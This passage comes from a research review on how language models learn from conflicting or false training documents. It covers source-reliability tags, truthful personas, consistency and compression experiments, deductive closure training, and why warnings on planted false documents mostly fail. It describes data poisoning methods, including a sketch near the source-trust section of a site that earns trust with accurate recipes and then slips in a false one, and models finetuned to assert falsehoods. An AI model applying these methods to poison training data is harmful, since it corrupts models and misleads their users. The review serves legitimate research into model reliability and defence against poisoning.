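1. In the first stage, the model trains on definitions with both tags, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. For the reliable tag, the answers always fit the person named, so xyz turns out to have been a queen. For the unreliable tag they never do. A definition may link abc to Socrates, but the answers about abc describe someone else. Each tag covers about 1,000 people, with five training questions per person.
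2. In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some have the reliable tag and some the unreliable one. There are no questions, so nothing in the training loss rewards the model for treating the tags differently, and its loss on both kinds of definition is almost identical.
3. The researchers then ask questions about the new aliases, with answers that fit the definitions whichever tag they had.

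The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it.

They describe the difference as small but significant, and it held up over 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. In the first stage, though, the model did slightly worse on aliases with misleading definitions than on aliases with no definition, so the false definitions still had some effect, even though using them made the training answers harder to predict.

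This account does not easily explain how the model handled definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. On the direct questions about names, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. The researchers have no explanation, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages' data together. On this test, the two-stage experiment looks more like a model learning to discount a bad source than one learning to favour a good source.

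In another experiment, when each tag was right for only half the people, it had no effect on what the model learned. When the tags were right for 95% of people, they influenced the model more than the evidence about the individual did. The model learned a definition that had the reliable tag but conflicted with the answers about that person more readily than one that had the unreliable tag but agreed with them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing one trusted document outweighing several that count against it, although the answers only gave details such as nationality and occupation and never explicitly denied the definition.

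The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In Pythia models, it became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B, but their results for T5, which has a different design, are hard to interpret. They also found a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and they found the effect in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on training on human text.

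### How training could produce the difference

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Suppose the model takes one small training step, of size η, on a definition whose gradient is g_d. The loss on a related question, with gradient g_q, then changes by roughly

ΔL_q ≈ −η (g_d · g_q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to a question that isn't in the training data. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question.

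Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. They suspect the cause is a known side effect of training on small batches, which pushes a model towards weights where gradients from different batches agree. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when a single batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model then did worse on everything, so this test doesn't establish the cause.

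The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions from the two sources in slightly different ways and learn to look up only the reliable ones. The simplest form of this seems unlikely, because a probe trained on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag had come with the alias's definition, at least with the standard word order. The model may still retrieve only what it stored in the "reliable" way. Either way, there is no sign that it keeps a label marking a claim as coming from a bad source. It seems to have learned the claim less well in the first place, and to no longer have access to the source when it answers.

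The model seems to have learned more than that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". To check this, the researchers skipped the first stage and used those words as the tags. The "is" definitions did better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

### Two news outlets

A second experiment is closer to the problem of conflicting documents, because its sources contradict each other about the same subject. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one attributed to TechNews and one to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers defined TechNews's reliability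 as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched it. They then tested the model on what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

The two outlets had equal numbers of documents about each of these 20 chatbots, so the repetition formula predicts that the model will agree with TechNews half the time. It did so in 98% of cases when TechNews was fully reliable, 100% when it was 90% reliable, 92% when it was 75% reliable, and 60% when the two outlets were equally reliable. The number of documents about each chatbot can't explain this pattern, so the model must have applied what it learned about the outlets' reliability on one set of chatbots to another.

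These effects are much larger than those in the tag experiments, but the test was also easier because the model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would behave the way the more reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive.

### Truthful text as a persona

Real web pages don't come with tags that make reliable sources so easy to identify. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models instead group sources by shared features. Writers who are usually right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or the other facts they accept. These writers form a truthful "persona". A model that infers this persona from the text so far continues as such a writer would, even on a subject where its training data includes nothing by that writer.

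The evidence comes partly from testing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activations on the question predicted whether its answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of about 65%. This is better than chance but far from reliable.

They then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on questions that shared no facts with them. For instance, knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer a question about weather and climate. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't produce the improvement, so practice in answering questions can't explain it.

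Some of this may be an artifact of the test. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning still lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can learn a general habit of giving true ones.

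The researchers tested the role of the training data by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each invented operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. Each equation named the source that produced it. In one version of the data, some sources were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In the other version, each source was right about a different subset of operators. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of source and operator that were not in the training data. The model trained on the first version gave true answers for truthful sources and false answers for untruthful ones. The model trained on the second version showed no clear pattern, and it gave false answers even for the source that had been the most truthful.

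In the data with consistent groups, probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it answered. Their accuracy was between 79% and 100%, compared with less than 50% for unrelated answers. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one based on the source.

The persona account explains which of the claims a model has learned it will repeat, whereas the tag experiments on implicit meta-learning concern how much the model learns from a document. If the persona account is right, a trusted correction would change the model's usual answer without removing the false one.

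### Newspapers against novels

The persona account doesn't specify which features mark a source as truthful. Li and colleagues tested several in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people with five details each: date of birth, place of birth, university, subject and employer. For each person they wrote five biographies in one style and five in another, with different details in each style. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the biographies and counted how often it then gave a higher probability to the details from the first style. A score of 50% means no preference.

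| Favoured style, if any, against its rival | All five details | Date of birth | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
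| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

The models preferred formal styles, but not by much. Dates of birth raised the averages considerably, and for the other details the models still preferred the casual version in at least four cases out of ten. They also preferred newspapers to novels, by 64.8% to 35.2%, when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the preference isn't due to the test sentences resembling newspaper prose. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences on Chinese text. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

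Li and colleagues suggest that models come to prefer a style because text in that style agrees more often with the rest of their data. To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A or B. For some people, they added neutral biographies that supported either group A's version or group B's. For the others, the model saw only one biography from each group, and it was tested on these people. It had no preference when the neutral biographies supported the two groups equally, but clearly favoured group A when they supported it nine to one. The model could even learn a rule that depended on whether the volume number of a single invented publication was above or below 1,000.

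The same treatment also changed the preference the model had from pretraining. When the added biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they favoured novels by nine to one, the model came to prefer novels. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, and it shows that a preference from pretraining takes little to undo, at least within a narrow set of synthetic biographies. It doesn't prove that pretraining created the preference in the same way. Proving that would require training a model from scratch on data with the agreement altered.

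### Famous names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues tested whether false documents plant a claim better when they cite respected authorities. They had Claude make small edits to their finished documents to produce three versions. The first replaced all the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, the second used believable fictional names, and the third removed every affiliation and other mark of credibility. Models trained on the three versions believed the planted claims equally, which suggests that apparent reliability doesn't matter much in false-document training.

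A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which did lower belief on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Those descriptions are highly technical, so a model trained on plain language may simply have been less prepared for them. The edit also changed much more of the text and often made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues conclude that apparent credibility plays only a secondary role.

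### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Krasheninnikov, Berglund and their colleagues trained their models on evidence of a source's reliability, while Slocum and colleagues only gave the source's name. In the tag experiments, the model could learn from examples about roughly 1,000 people that one tag helps predict answers. In the false documents, a famous name was no more useful for prediction than an invented one. The model's knowledge of the named institution had to come from pretraining, where hoaxes may cite respected authorities as readily as honest pages do. One of Slocum and colleagues' synthetic conversations cites a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*, in support of baking cakes at 450°F. Likewise, an explicit warning may have little effect unless the model has learned that such warnings predict something.

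That can't be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues' newspaper style was also only on display and still had an effect. But style affects a whole document, and all three versions with different names kept the technical style of the originals. Only the edit that changed the style changed belief. Both results may therefore mean that models respond more to how a text is written than to whom it cites.

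The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of two conflicting versions of a fact, so even a slight preference for one would be visible. In the credibility test, nothing in the finetuning data contradicted the false documents, and there were enough of these documents for the model to learn most plausible claims regardless of the names in them. A preference of 60 to 40 could easily go unnoticed under those conditions. It might reappear with 1,000 documents instead of 40,000, or with true documents added, but the test covered neither case.

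Neither model size nor batch size explains the gap. Both the tag effect and the preference for newspapers grew with model size, so Llama 3.3 70B should have been more sensitive to credibility than the small models. Its training batches were also smaller, with eight documents compared with 256 in the tag experiments, and smaller batches generally strengthened the tag effect.

Pythia, Llama 2, Alpaca and GPT-3 all date from 2023 or earlier, so results from them are a weak guide to current systems. The credibility test is the most direct follow-up on a later and larger model. It is a single comparison within a study of something else, so it is evidence against the idea that a famous name is enough to make a source credible, but not against learned trust in general. The strongest form of the view remains untested because Berglund and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave the opposing sources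 equal numbers of documents about the subjects they tested. Their results show that models favor the source with the better record when the numbers are equal, but nobody seems to have measured how many forum posts it takes to outweigh one textbook page.

Learning which sources to trust would not always make a model more accurate either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that popular conspiracy theories could poison a model because they seem to support each other, and Li and colleagues' reversal shows how this might happen. The model came to prefer novels because other documents agreed with them, even though all of those documents were invented. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a site full of accurate recipes, waiting for models to learn that it agrees with other sources, and then adding a page with instructions to bake cakes at 450°F.

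## The view that truth wins because it is consistent

A third view holds that a model is usually less likely to learn a false claim than an equally common true one, because true statements fit together. Thousands of correct multiplications follow one rule, while mistakes can take many forms. A model can predict the correct answers by learning the rule, but it has to memorise the mistakes one at a time. In its strongest form, the view holds that truth is easier to learn, so a model learns it rather than falsehoods that are just as common or even somewhat more common, unless the falsehoods form a coherent system of their own.

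The view relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to a text, a suitable code can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so reducing the training loss means finding a shorter description of the data. A rule that covers many cases shortens the description a lot.

True statements may also help a model predict one another even when no shared rule connects them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer model trained on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones in its activations, which lowered its loss on later text. Such training rewards a model for tracking whether statements are true, but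 not for favouring true ones, because after a false statement the model does best by predicting another false one.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 multiplication problems, each appearing once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong answers follow the rule that a × b equals a × (b − 1), so 7 × 8 comes out as 49. In the other, each wrong answer is a random choice from eight plausible mistakes, such as 54, 57 or 63 for 7 × 8.

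A learner can describe the systematic version with two short rules and one bit per answer to mark which rule applies. For the random version, it also has to record which of the eight slips produced each wrong answer, because the slips in other problems don't help predict it. This takes three bits per wrong answer, or 3,000 bits in all.

A learner that doesn't store the slips gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and each slip 1/16. This looks like a preference for truth, but it only follows the frequency formula. With systematic errors, 56 and 49 get 1/2 each and the apparent preference disappears. Comparing the truth with one mistake at a time therefore can't distinguish a model that favours truth from one that only follows frequency.

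### A measure that allows for many mistakes

In the main experiments on this view, Krestnikov (2026, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*) trained small models, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, from scratch on step-by-step solutions to synthetic problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. When half the solutions contained random errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one in 83% of pairs. When wrong solutions were nine times as common as correct ones, it still did so in 67%.

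A later version, retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, withdraws several of the original claims and uses a better measure:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum covers all the false solutions that the error generator could have produced for that problem. In the main corpus, each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that only matches frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the false ones together, so the correct solution's share is 0.5 however many false ones there are. In the multiplication example, the share is (1/2) / (1/2 + 8 × 1/16) = 0.5.

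At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions had a share of 59.0%. The same models preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, so about three quarters of the correct solutions' apparent advantage came from splitting the probability given to false ones. The remaining advantage is a real but modest departure from counting. Krestnikov found it on two corpora at this size. He also reports a replication with models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, whose training covered only 44% of the data.

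Smaller models showed no such preference. In the two smallest, the share was more than 50 points below the pair score, so it must have been below half. This is weak evidence of whether they favoured truth or falsehood, because weak models get low shares on this measure anyway. A model that is bad at algebra spreads some probability over every plausible string, only one of which is correct. In a check on Wikipedia text, even models trained only on genuine paragraphs gave the original name a share of 1.7% to 5.6%, against an average of 2,764 substitutes.

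Krestnikov also increased the number of false solutions. The table gives results for the 86-million-parameter model, averaged over two training runs. These results include some problems that were excluded from the stricter test that produced the 59.0% figure. The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions are about equally long, because longer strings tend to be less probable.

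| False solutions per correct one | Share if the model only counts | Measured share | Measured share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

At every ratio, the model gives correct solutions more probability than their share of the training data, but when false solutions outnumber them four to one, the false ones still get most of the probability. Consistency seems to help, but frequency still matters. The advantage might also be temporary. Training loss on these data is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, so the extra probability may reflect what the model learns first, and longer training might remove it.

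### When the mistakes follow a rule

To create systematic errors, Krestnikov applied one wrong rule to each type of problem, including the multiplication rule above. The truth then had no advantage. On problems with solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, slightly below what would be expected from counting alone.

When the mix of correct and false solutions was uneven, models preferred the more common kind, so a true rule in the minority evidently gains no advantage from being true. Each problem now has only one false solution, so comparing pairs is a fair test again. With 40% of the solutions correct, the smallest model preferred the correct one in 27.8% of pairs, and with 20% correct it did so in 9.6%.

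The first version also reported an intermediate case in which the generator picked one of several wrong rules at random for each problem. The model preferred the truth in 46.6% of pairs with one wrong rule, 77.6% with two, and 88.3% with ten. This increase could mean that false systems lose as they become less coherent, but a model that only counted how often each rule appeared would also show a jump, because two equally common wrong rules would each get a quarter of the probability and the truth would get half. The later version treats the experiment as a negative control.

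It adds another control in which the model can learn which wrong rule applies to which problem. This changed the truth's share, but the compared corpora were not matched, and a share below 50% remains unexplained. Compression is therefore one interpretation of the result, as Krestnikov accepts. The contrast between random and systematic errors is better supported. It also appears when the 86-million-parameter models write out their own solutions. On factoring problems, models trained with random errors were right 70.4% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those trained with systematic errors.

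### Agreement among false documents

The documents researchers use to plant a claim are systematic errors by design. They all give 450°F, and the shared universe context supplies consistent reasons and consequences. The view therefore predicts that truth will have little advantage over them, and that making false documents more consistent will make them more effective.

The second prediction fits a result from Slocum and colleagues. Revising poor documents to agree with the universe context strengthened the planted claim much more than making them look realistic did. Coherence can strengthen a false claim as well as a true one, because a set of documents can be coherent without agreeing with anything outside it.

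The repetition view can also explain this result. A document that contradicts the universe context might give the correct oven temperature, in which case revising it removes a true document and adds a false one. The revisions were not designed to separate the two explanations, which would require keeping the number of times the documents state the central claim fixed and varying only whether the surrounding details agree.

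Other evidence suggests that the surrounding story matters. When a second model argued against a planted claim, the trained models often defended it by citing supporting details from the invented background. This doesn't establish that those details made the claim easier to learn.

### Deductive closure training

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to correct models. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, started from the observation that ordinary training makes a model more likely to state what is in its data, but not necessarily what follows from it. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that can be inferred from them. Their method works in three steps:

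1. The model takes a seed statement and writes other statements that it implies or that contradict it.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The procedure then chooses the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no inconsistency. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false.
3. The researchers finetune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to label the others false.

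Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a seed statement, that cakes bake at 450°F. It gives 0.2 to an implication, that cakes need a hotter oven than roast chicken, and 0.9 to a contradiction, that a cake at 450°F burns before its middle sets. Accepting the seed means accepting the implication and rejecting the contradiction, which scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. Rejecting the seed allows the implication to be rejected and the contradiction accepted, which scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The procedure therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

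Akyürek and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, so their results are best read as evidence about older models. On CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things, the model classified 71.7% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 83.5% after training on labels it had worked out from its own statements. Without the consistency step, it scored 77.5%. Training only on the seeds the model judged likely to be true gave 80.0%, and the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear how much the implications added. The model did become more coherent. The share of pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland" in which it called both statements true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%.

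The method can also add new information, in which case the researchers fix the seed as true and the consistency step only discards generated statements that conflict with it. They tested this on MQUAKE, a set of questions about the consequences of altered facts. With ten alterations, plain finetuning gave 0.7% correct answers, and training on implications that drew on related background knowledge gave 41.7%. With 1,000 alterations, the best version of the method reached only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for plain finetuning. These altered facts were counterfactual, so the experiment in effect planted false claims and trained the model to accept their consequences. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method could train models towards logically consistent falsehoods.

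That limits what consistency could do against a planted claim, because false-document training also changes a model's answers about the claim's consequences. If the model in the cake example now gave the seed 0.9, the implication 0.8 and the contradiction 0.2, accepting the seed would score 0.576, while rejecting it would score at most 0.064. The procedure would then train the model further on the falsehood. It can correct a belief only where enough of the model's related knowledge is still intact.

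Later work has mostly kept deductive closure training's use of implications. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, credit deductive closure training with the idea, and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing implications that help it learn a passage. Accuracy on questions about passages the model could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The reward depends on answering questions about the passage, so it would not favour a true passage over a false one. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses the implication-writing model from that work unchanged. This line of research has become a way to make models learn documents thoroughly, and it leaves checking whether the documents are true to whoever chooses them.

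### Facts that follow no rule

Mathematics is unusually favourable to the consistency view because one rule determines many answers. But a model that has learned everything else about a sport still has to memorise who won a particular race, since no rule determines it, and the wrong name would take no more space to store than the right one.

Krestnikov's tests outside mathematics are consistent with this. In one, Krestnikov replaced names or other details in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs so that each had a single false version. Models of all four sizes preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. With random replacements the figure was around 70%, but that kind of comparison can't show a preference. The share measure couldn't settle the question either, because even the models trained on genuine text scored so low on it.

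Most facts are connected to more facts than a race result is, but to fewer than a law of arithmetic is. An inverse cube law of gravity would conflict with planetary orbits, tides and satellite engineering. If Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to LIV Golf, a few tournament reports would be wrong and little else would change. Planted claims about events like this hold up better than planted claims about basic physics, but the repetition view predicts that too.

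### Corrections that explain the mistake

Unlike the other two views, the consistency view predicts that a correction explaining why a claim is false will work better than a bare denial of the same length. Explaining that at 450°F the outside of a cake browns and sets before the middle has cooked connects the correct temperature to other things the model has learned about heat and food, while merely stating "cakes bake at 350°F, not 450°F" adds one isolated statement. The advantage should be greater on indirect tasks, such as programming the smart oven. It should also be greater for false claims about gravity than for those about a golfer's decision, which has few consequences that an explanation could cite.

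No published experiment seems to have compared explanatory corrections with bare denials against a planted claim. Some of Krestnikov's experiments come close, though they used tiny models trained on no ordinary text. In one, the false solutions came with observations that refuted them, such as a prediction of 40 for 10 × 5 followed by a count of 50 objects. This hardly changed the models' relative loss on correct and false solutions to plain problems. The false rule is always wrong by the same formula, so a model can learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Explaining each mismatch didn't help, whether with a different excuse each time or one standard correction. On plain problems, the models still preferred the correct answer only 48% to 50% of the time.

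Another experiment made the error harder to learn as a pattern. Each solution ended with a check, such as undoing a multiplication by dividing. A correct solution always left a difference of zero, while a false one left a number that varied from problem to problem. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 44.3% when the training and test solutions had no check. But when Krestnikov tested the models trained with checks on problems without them, they preferred the correct answer only 43.3% of the time. They seem to have learned what a successful check looks like without changing their answers where there was no check. A larger model with far more background knowledge might make better use of an explanation. But if it behaved the same way, it could explain why a cake burns at 450°F and still put that temperature in a recipe.

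## Whether a warning on a false document stops the model from learning it

A warning is easier to add than an explanation because whoever adds it needs to know only that a document is false, not why, and can put the same sentence on thousands of documents. But in the experiments so far, models trained on false documents with plain warnings still learned most of the claims as true.

### Models recognise the warning but still learn the claim

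Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every false document and trained on the documents as before. In the simplest version, they labelled the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In a more conspicuous version, they labelled it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". In the longest, which ran to several sentences, they summarised the false universe context and pointed out which parts were untrue.

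All three warnings lowered belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity. They had little or no effect on the other three classes of claim, where the longer and more conspicuous warnings did no better than the simple one. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the warning and recognised that the documents were false.

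The researchers also tried invented conversations instead of documents, in case models are more critical of text in that form. They put the warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply. The warning lowered belief in egregious claims in both positions, slightly more in the user's question, but did not affect belief in the more plausible ones.

Giving models general information about the technique did not change their belief in the planted claims either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about false-document training before planting the claims. With another set, they planted the claims first and then put the post in the system prompt. After training on false documents, a model also rated documents on its planted subject as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible claims, it rated them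 as more realistic than genuine web pages.

The difference between the classes is odd if the warnings made the models disregard the documents. Belief in every claim should then return to its level before training, for methane-absorbing Roman concrete as surely as for the inverse cube law. One possibility is that a warning only slightly weakens what each document teaches. Even a slight weakening would show for egregious claims, because they are hard to plant. The more plausible claims mostly take hold by 10,000 documents, and the usual training set has 40,000, so the warned documents could lose much of their effect and still be enough to plant them. Repeating the test with 2,000 documents would help to check this.

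### The same claims with and without warnings

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) made a similar comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with more forceful warnings before and after each document. One 66-word warning describes the scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Penman mainly wanted to test a remedy that alters the gradients during training, and used ordinary finetuning on documents with and without warnings as baselines.

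Two of the four test sets came from Mayne and colleagues. Penman credits their 2026 preprint with showing that the failure of warnings is robust and with naming it Negation Neglect. The documents in one set falsely state that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Those in the other describe an invented dentist in Portland called Brennan Reeve Holloway. Penman mixed each set of about 10,000 documents with an equal amount of other text and trained on the mixture for 656 steps.

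The other two sets were much smaller and covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities, each from a different field. For each novelist or entity, Penman trained a fresh LoRA for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it, at ten times the learning rate.

A judge model then sorted the answers into four categories:

- An answer is "absorbed" if it presents the claim as true. Inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice counts, even if the answer never repeats the claim itself.
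- An answer is "resisted" if it is coherent and treats the content as false.
- An answer is "resisted and cites provenance" if it also attributes the content to its stated source. Penman used this category only for runs with the remedy.
- An answer is "incoherent" if the text has broken down.

The table gives the share of answers that resisted the claim after ordinary finetuning. The margins are 95% confidence intervals across repeated runs with the documents in different orders.

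| Planted subject | Unwarned documents | Warned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% ± 7 | 22% ± 3 |
| The dentist | 30% ± 20 | 0% ± 0 |
| 24 novelists | 1% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 |
| 50 entities from different fields | 7% ± 2 | 12% ± 2 |

On average, the models resisted the claims in 15% of answers after training on unwarned documents and 9% after training on warned ones. This drop comes entirely from the dentist, whose unwarned figure is too uncertain to be good evidence that warnings backfire. Warnings increased resistance only for the 50 entities, and that increase, though outside the margins of error, was only five percentage points. Penman also tested the models every five steps during the two long runs. With or without warnings, their answers started out fairly neutral and drifted towards belief as they trained on more of the documents.

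These results mostly agree with those of Slocum and colleagues. The model had no earlier knowledge of the dentist, the novelists or the 50 entities, so only the warning gave it a reason to reject them. Sheeran's medal fits less well. It seems about as far-fetched as anything in the egregious class, where Slocum and colleagues found that warnings helped. But the claim conflicts with reports of one race rather than a whole body of science, so it may belong with the events before the knowledge cutoff. Qwen3-8B is also about a ninth the size of Llama 3.3 70B and may know less about sprinting. With only one claim of this kind, we can't tell which difference matters.

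Both studies used openly available models well below the current frontier, so a more capable model might make better use of a warning during training. Slocum and colleagues found that planting claims worked best on the largest model they tried, GPT-4.1, but they planted those claims without warnings.

### Too small a part of the text

Penman tentatively suggests that the warning may be too small a part of the text. Slocum and colleagues' simplest warning is about 20 tokens long, which is just under 4% of the total when added to a 500-token article about cakes. Penman's example warning would be perhaps 80 tokens long. Putting one before the article and one after it would raise the share to 160 of 660 tokens, or 24%.

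A model soon memorises a warning that appears on every document, so the warning can make up a much smaller share of the loss than of the tokens. If the average loss per token falls to 0.01 for a 20-token warning and stays at 2 for an article of about 500 tokens, the warning contributes 0.2 to a total loss of about 1,000.

Slocum and colleagues' long preamble did no better than their single sentence on plausible claims, and Penman's much longer warnings also failed. The main problem is therefore more likely to be what the model learns from the rest of the document than the length of the warning.

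### Nothing in the loss ties the claim to the warning

A warning doesn't change the text of the false article, so the model still lowers its training loss by predicting 450°F after "bake the cake at". It could learn to predict 450°F only after a warning and keep predicting 350°F elsewhere, or it could learn to predict 450°F everywhere. If it gives 450°F a probability of 0.95 in the warned documents, its loss on that prediction is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, in both cases. The two outcomes differ only when someone asks about cakes without giving a warning, and the false documents contain no examples of that. Training on ordinary recipes would favour the first outcome, but a random sample of web pages won't contain many recipes.

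*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes an experiment in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, determined whether a model believed a false fact only when a tag stated it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on false documents, each preceded by a tag stating the false fact, and excluded the tag from the loss. They used the same training text at three learning rates. At all three, the model quickly came to believe a false fact when the tag contained it. It didn't believe the fact without the tag at the lowest rate, but did at two and four times that rate.

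A low learning rate isn't enough to make warnings work, though. Penman's long runs used a slightly lower rate on the same model, which still learned the claims. One relevant difference is that the tag stated the claim, so the model could predict much of the document from the tag and had less to store in its weights. A notice that only labels a document as false doesn't help the model predict a detail like 450°F.

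### The instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that prevented a model from learning false claims as true. They trained the model on invented conversations, each beginning with a system prompt that gave the false universe context, labelled it as false, and instructed the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". When they tested the model without the system prompt, it did not treat the claims, including the plausible ones, as true.

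They think this training affected the part of the model that plays roles and did not change its ordinary, truthful behaviour. Alternatively, the system prompt may have worked like the tag, by supplying content that the model would otherwise have had to store. This can't be the whole explanation, because their longest warning also summarised the false content and still had little effect on plausible claims.

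The instruction to pretend also worked less well in documents than in conversations, where it prevented belief altogether. When the researchers put it at the top of each document, it prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered belief on the test that compares full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Developers train assistants on many conversations in which the right reply depends on the system prompt, but probably on few documents in which a notice at the top changes the meaning of everything below it. If so, this result fits the view that models use a signal once training has taught them that it predicts something.

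The instruction probably has to be in the training data to work. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) generated answers under an instruction to assert a false fact and never acknowledge that it was false. They then deleted the instruction and finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on the answers, separately for each of 12 facts. Every resulting model asserted the false version.

The models didn't always represent the false version as true. For some facts, a probe on their activations still scored statements of the true version as more true than those of the false one. The researchers also trained models on answers written from a coherent description of a world in which the false version was true, which is closer to false-document training. After that, the probe scored the false version as more true for most facts. A detailed description therefore seems to change what a model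 represents as true more than an instruction to assert the claim does.

A model that repeats a false claim without representing it as true can also give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, meaning answers that conflict with what developers want from an assistant. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the true fact most strongly gave the most misaligned answers.

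### Whether training favours belief

Another explanation, which Penman attributes to Mayne and colleagues, is that finetuning has a built-in tendency to make models represent the claims in their training documents as true. On this account, some settings of the weights let the model fit the documents while treating the claims as false, but these settings are unstable, and further training eventually moves the model away from them.

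The models in Penman's long runs drifted towards belief, which fits this account, but a model that simply learned the claim gradually would drift in the same way. Those runs also didn't start with a model that had learned the documents as fiction, so they can't show whether ordinary training would undo that state. Some of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models learned to assert a claim while still representing the truth, which suggests that the tendency isn't universal.

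The account also doesn't explain why belief is the default. One plausible guess is that most pretraining text in the style of a news report or textbook describes the world as its writer thought it was, so the model has been trained far more to store such text as fact than as a list of things that never happened. If so, this could also explain why the model believes a false claim despite the warning when believing and disbelieving it would give the same loss.

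### Notices, corrections and denials within a sentence

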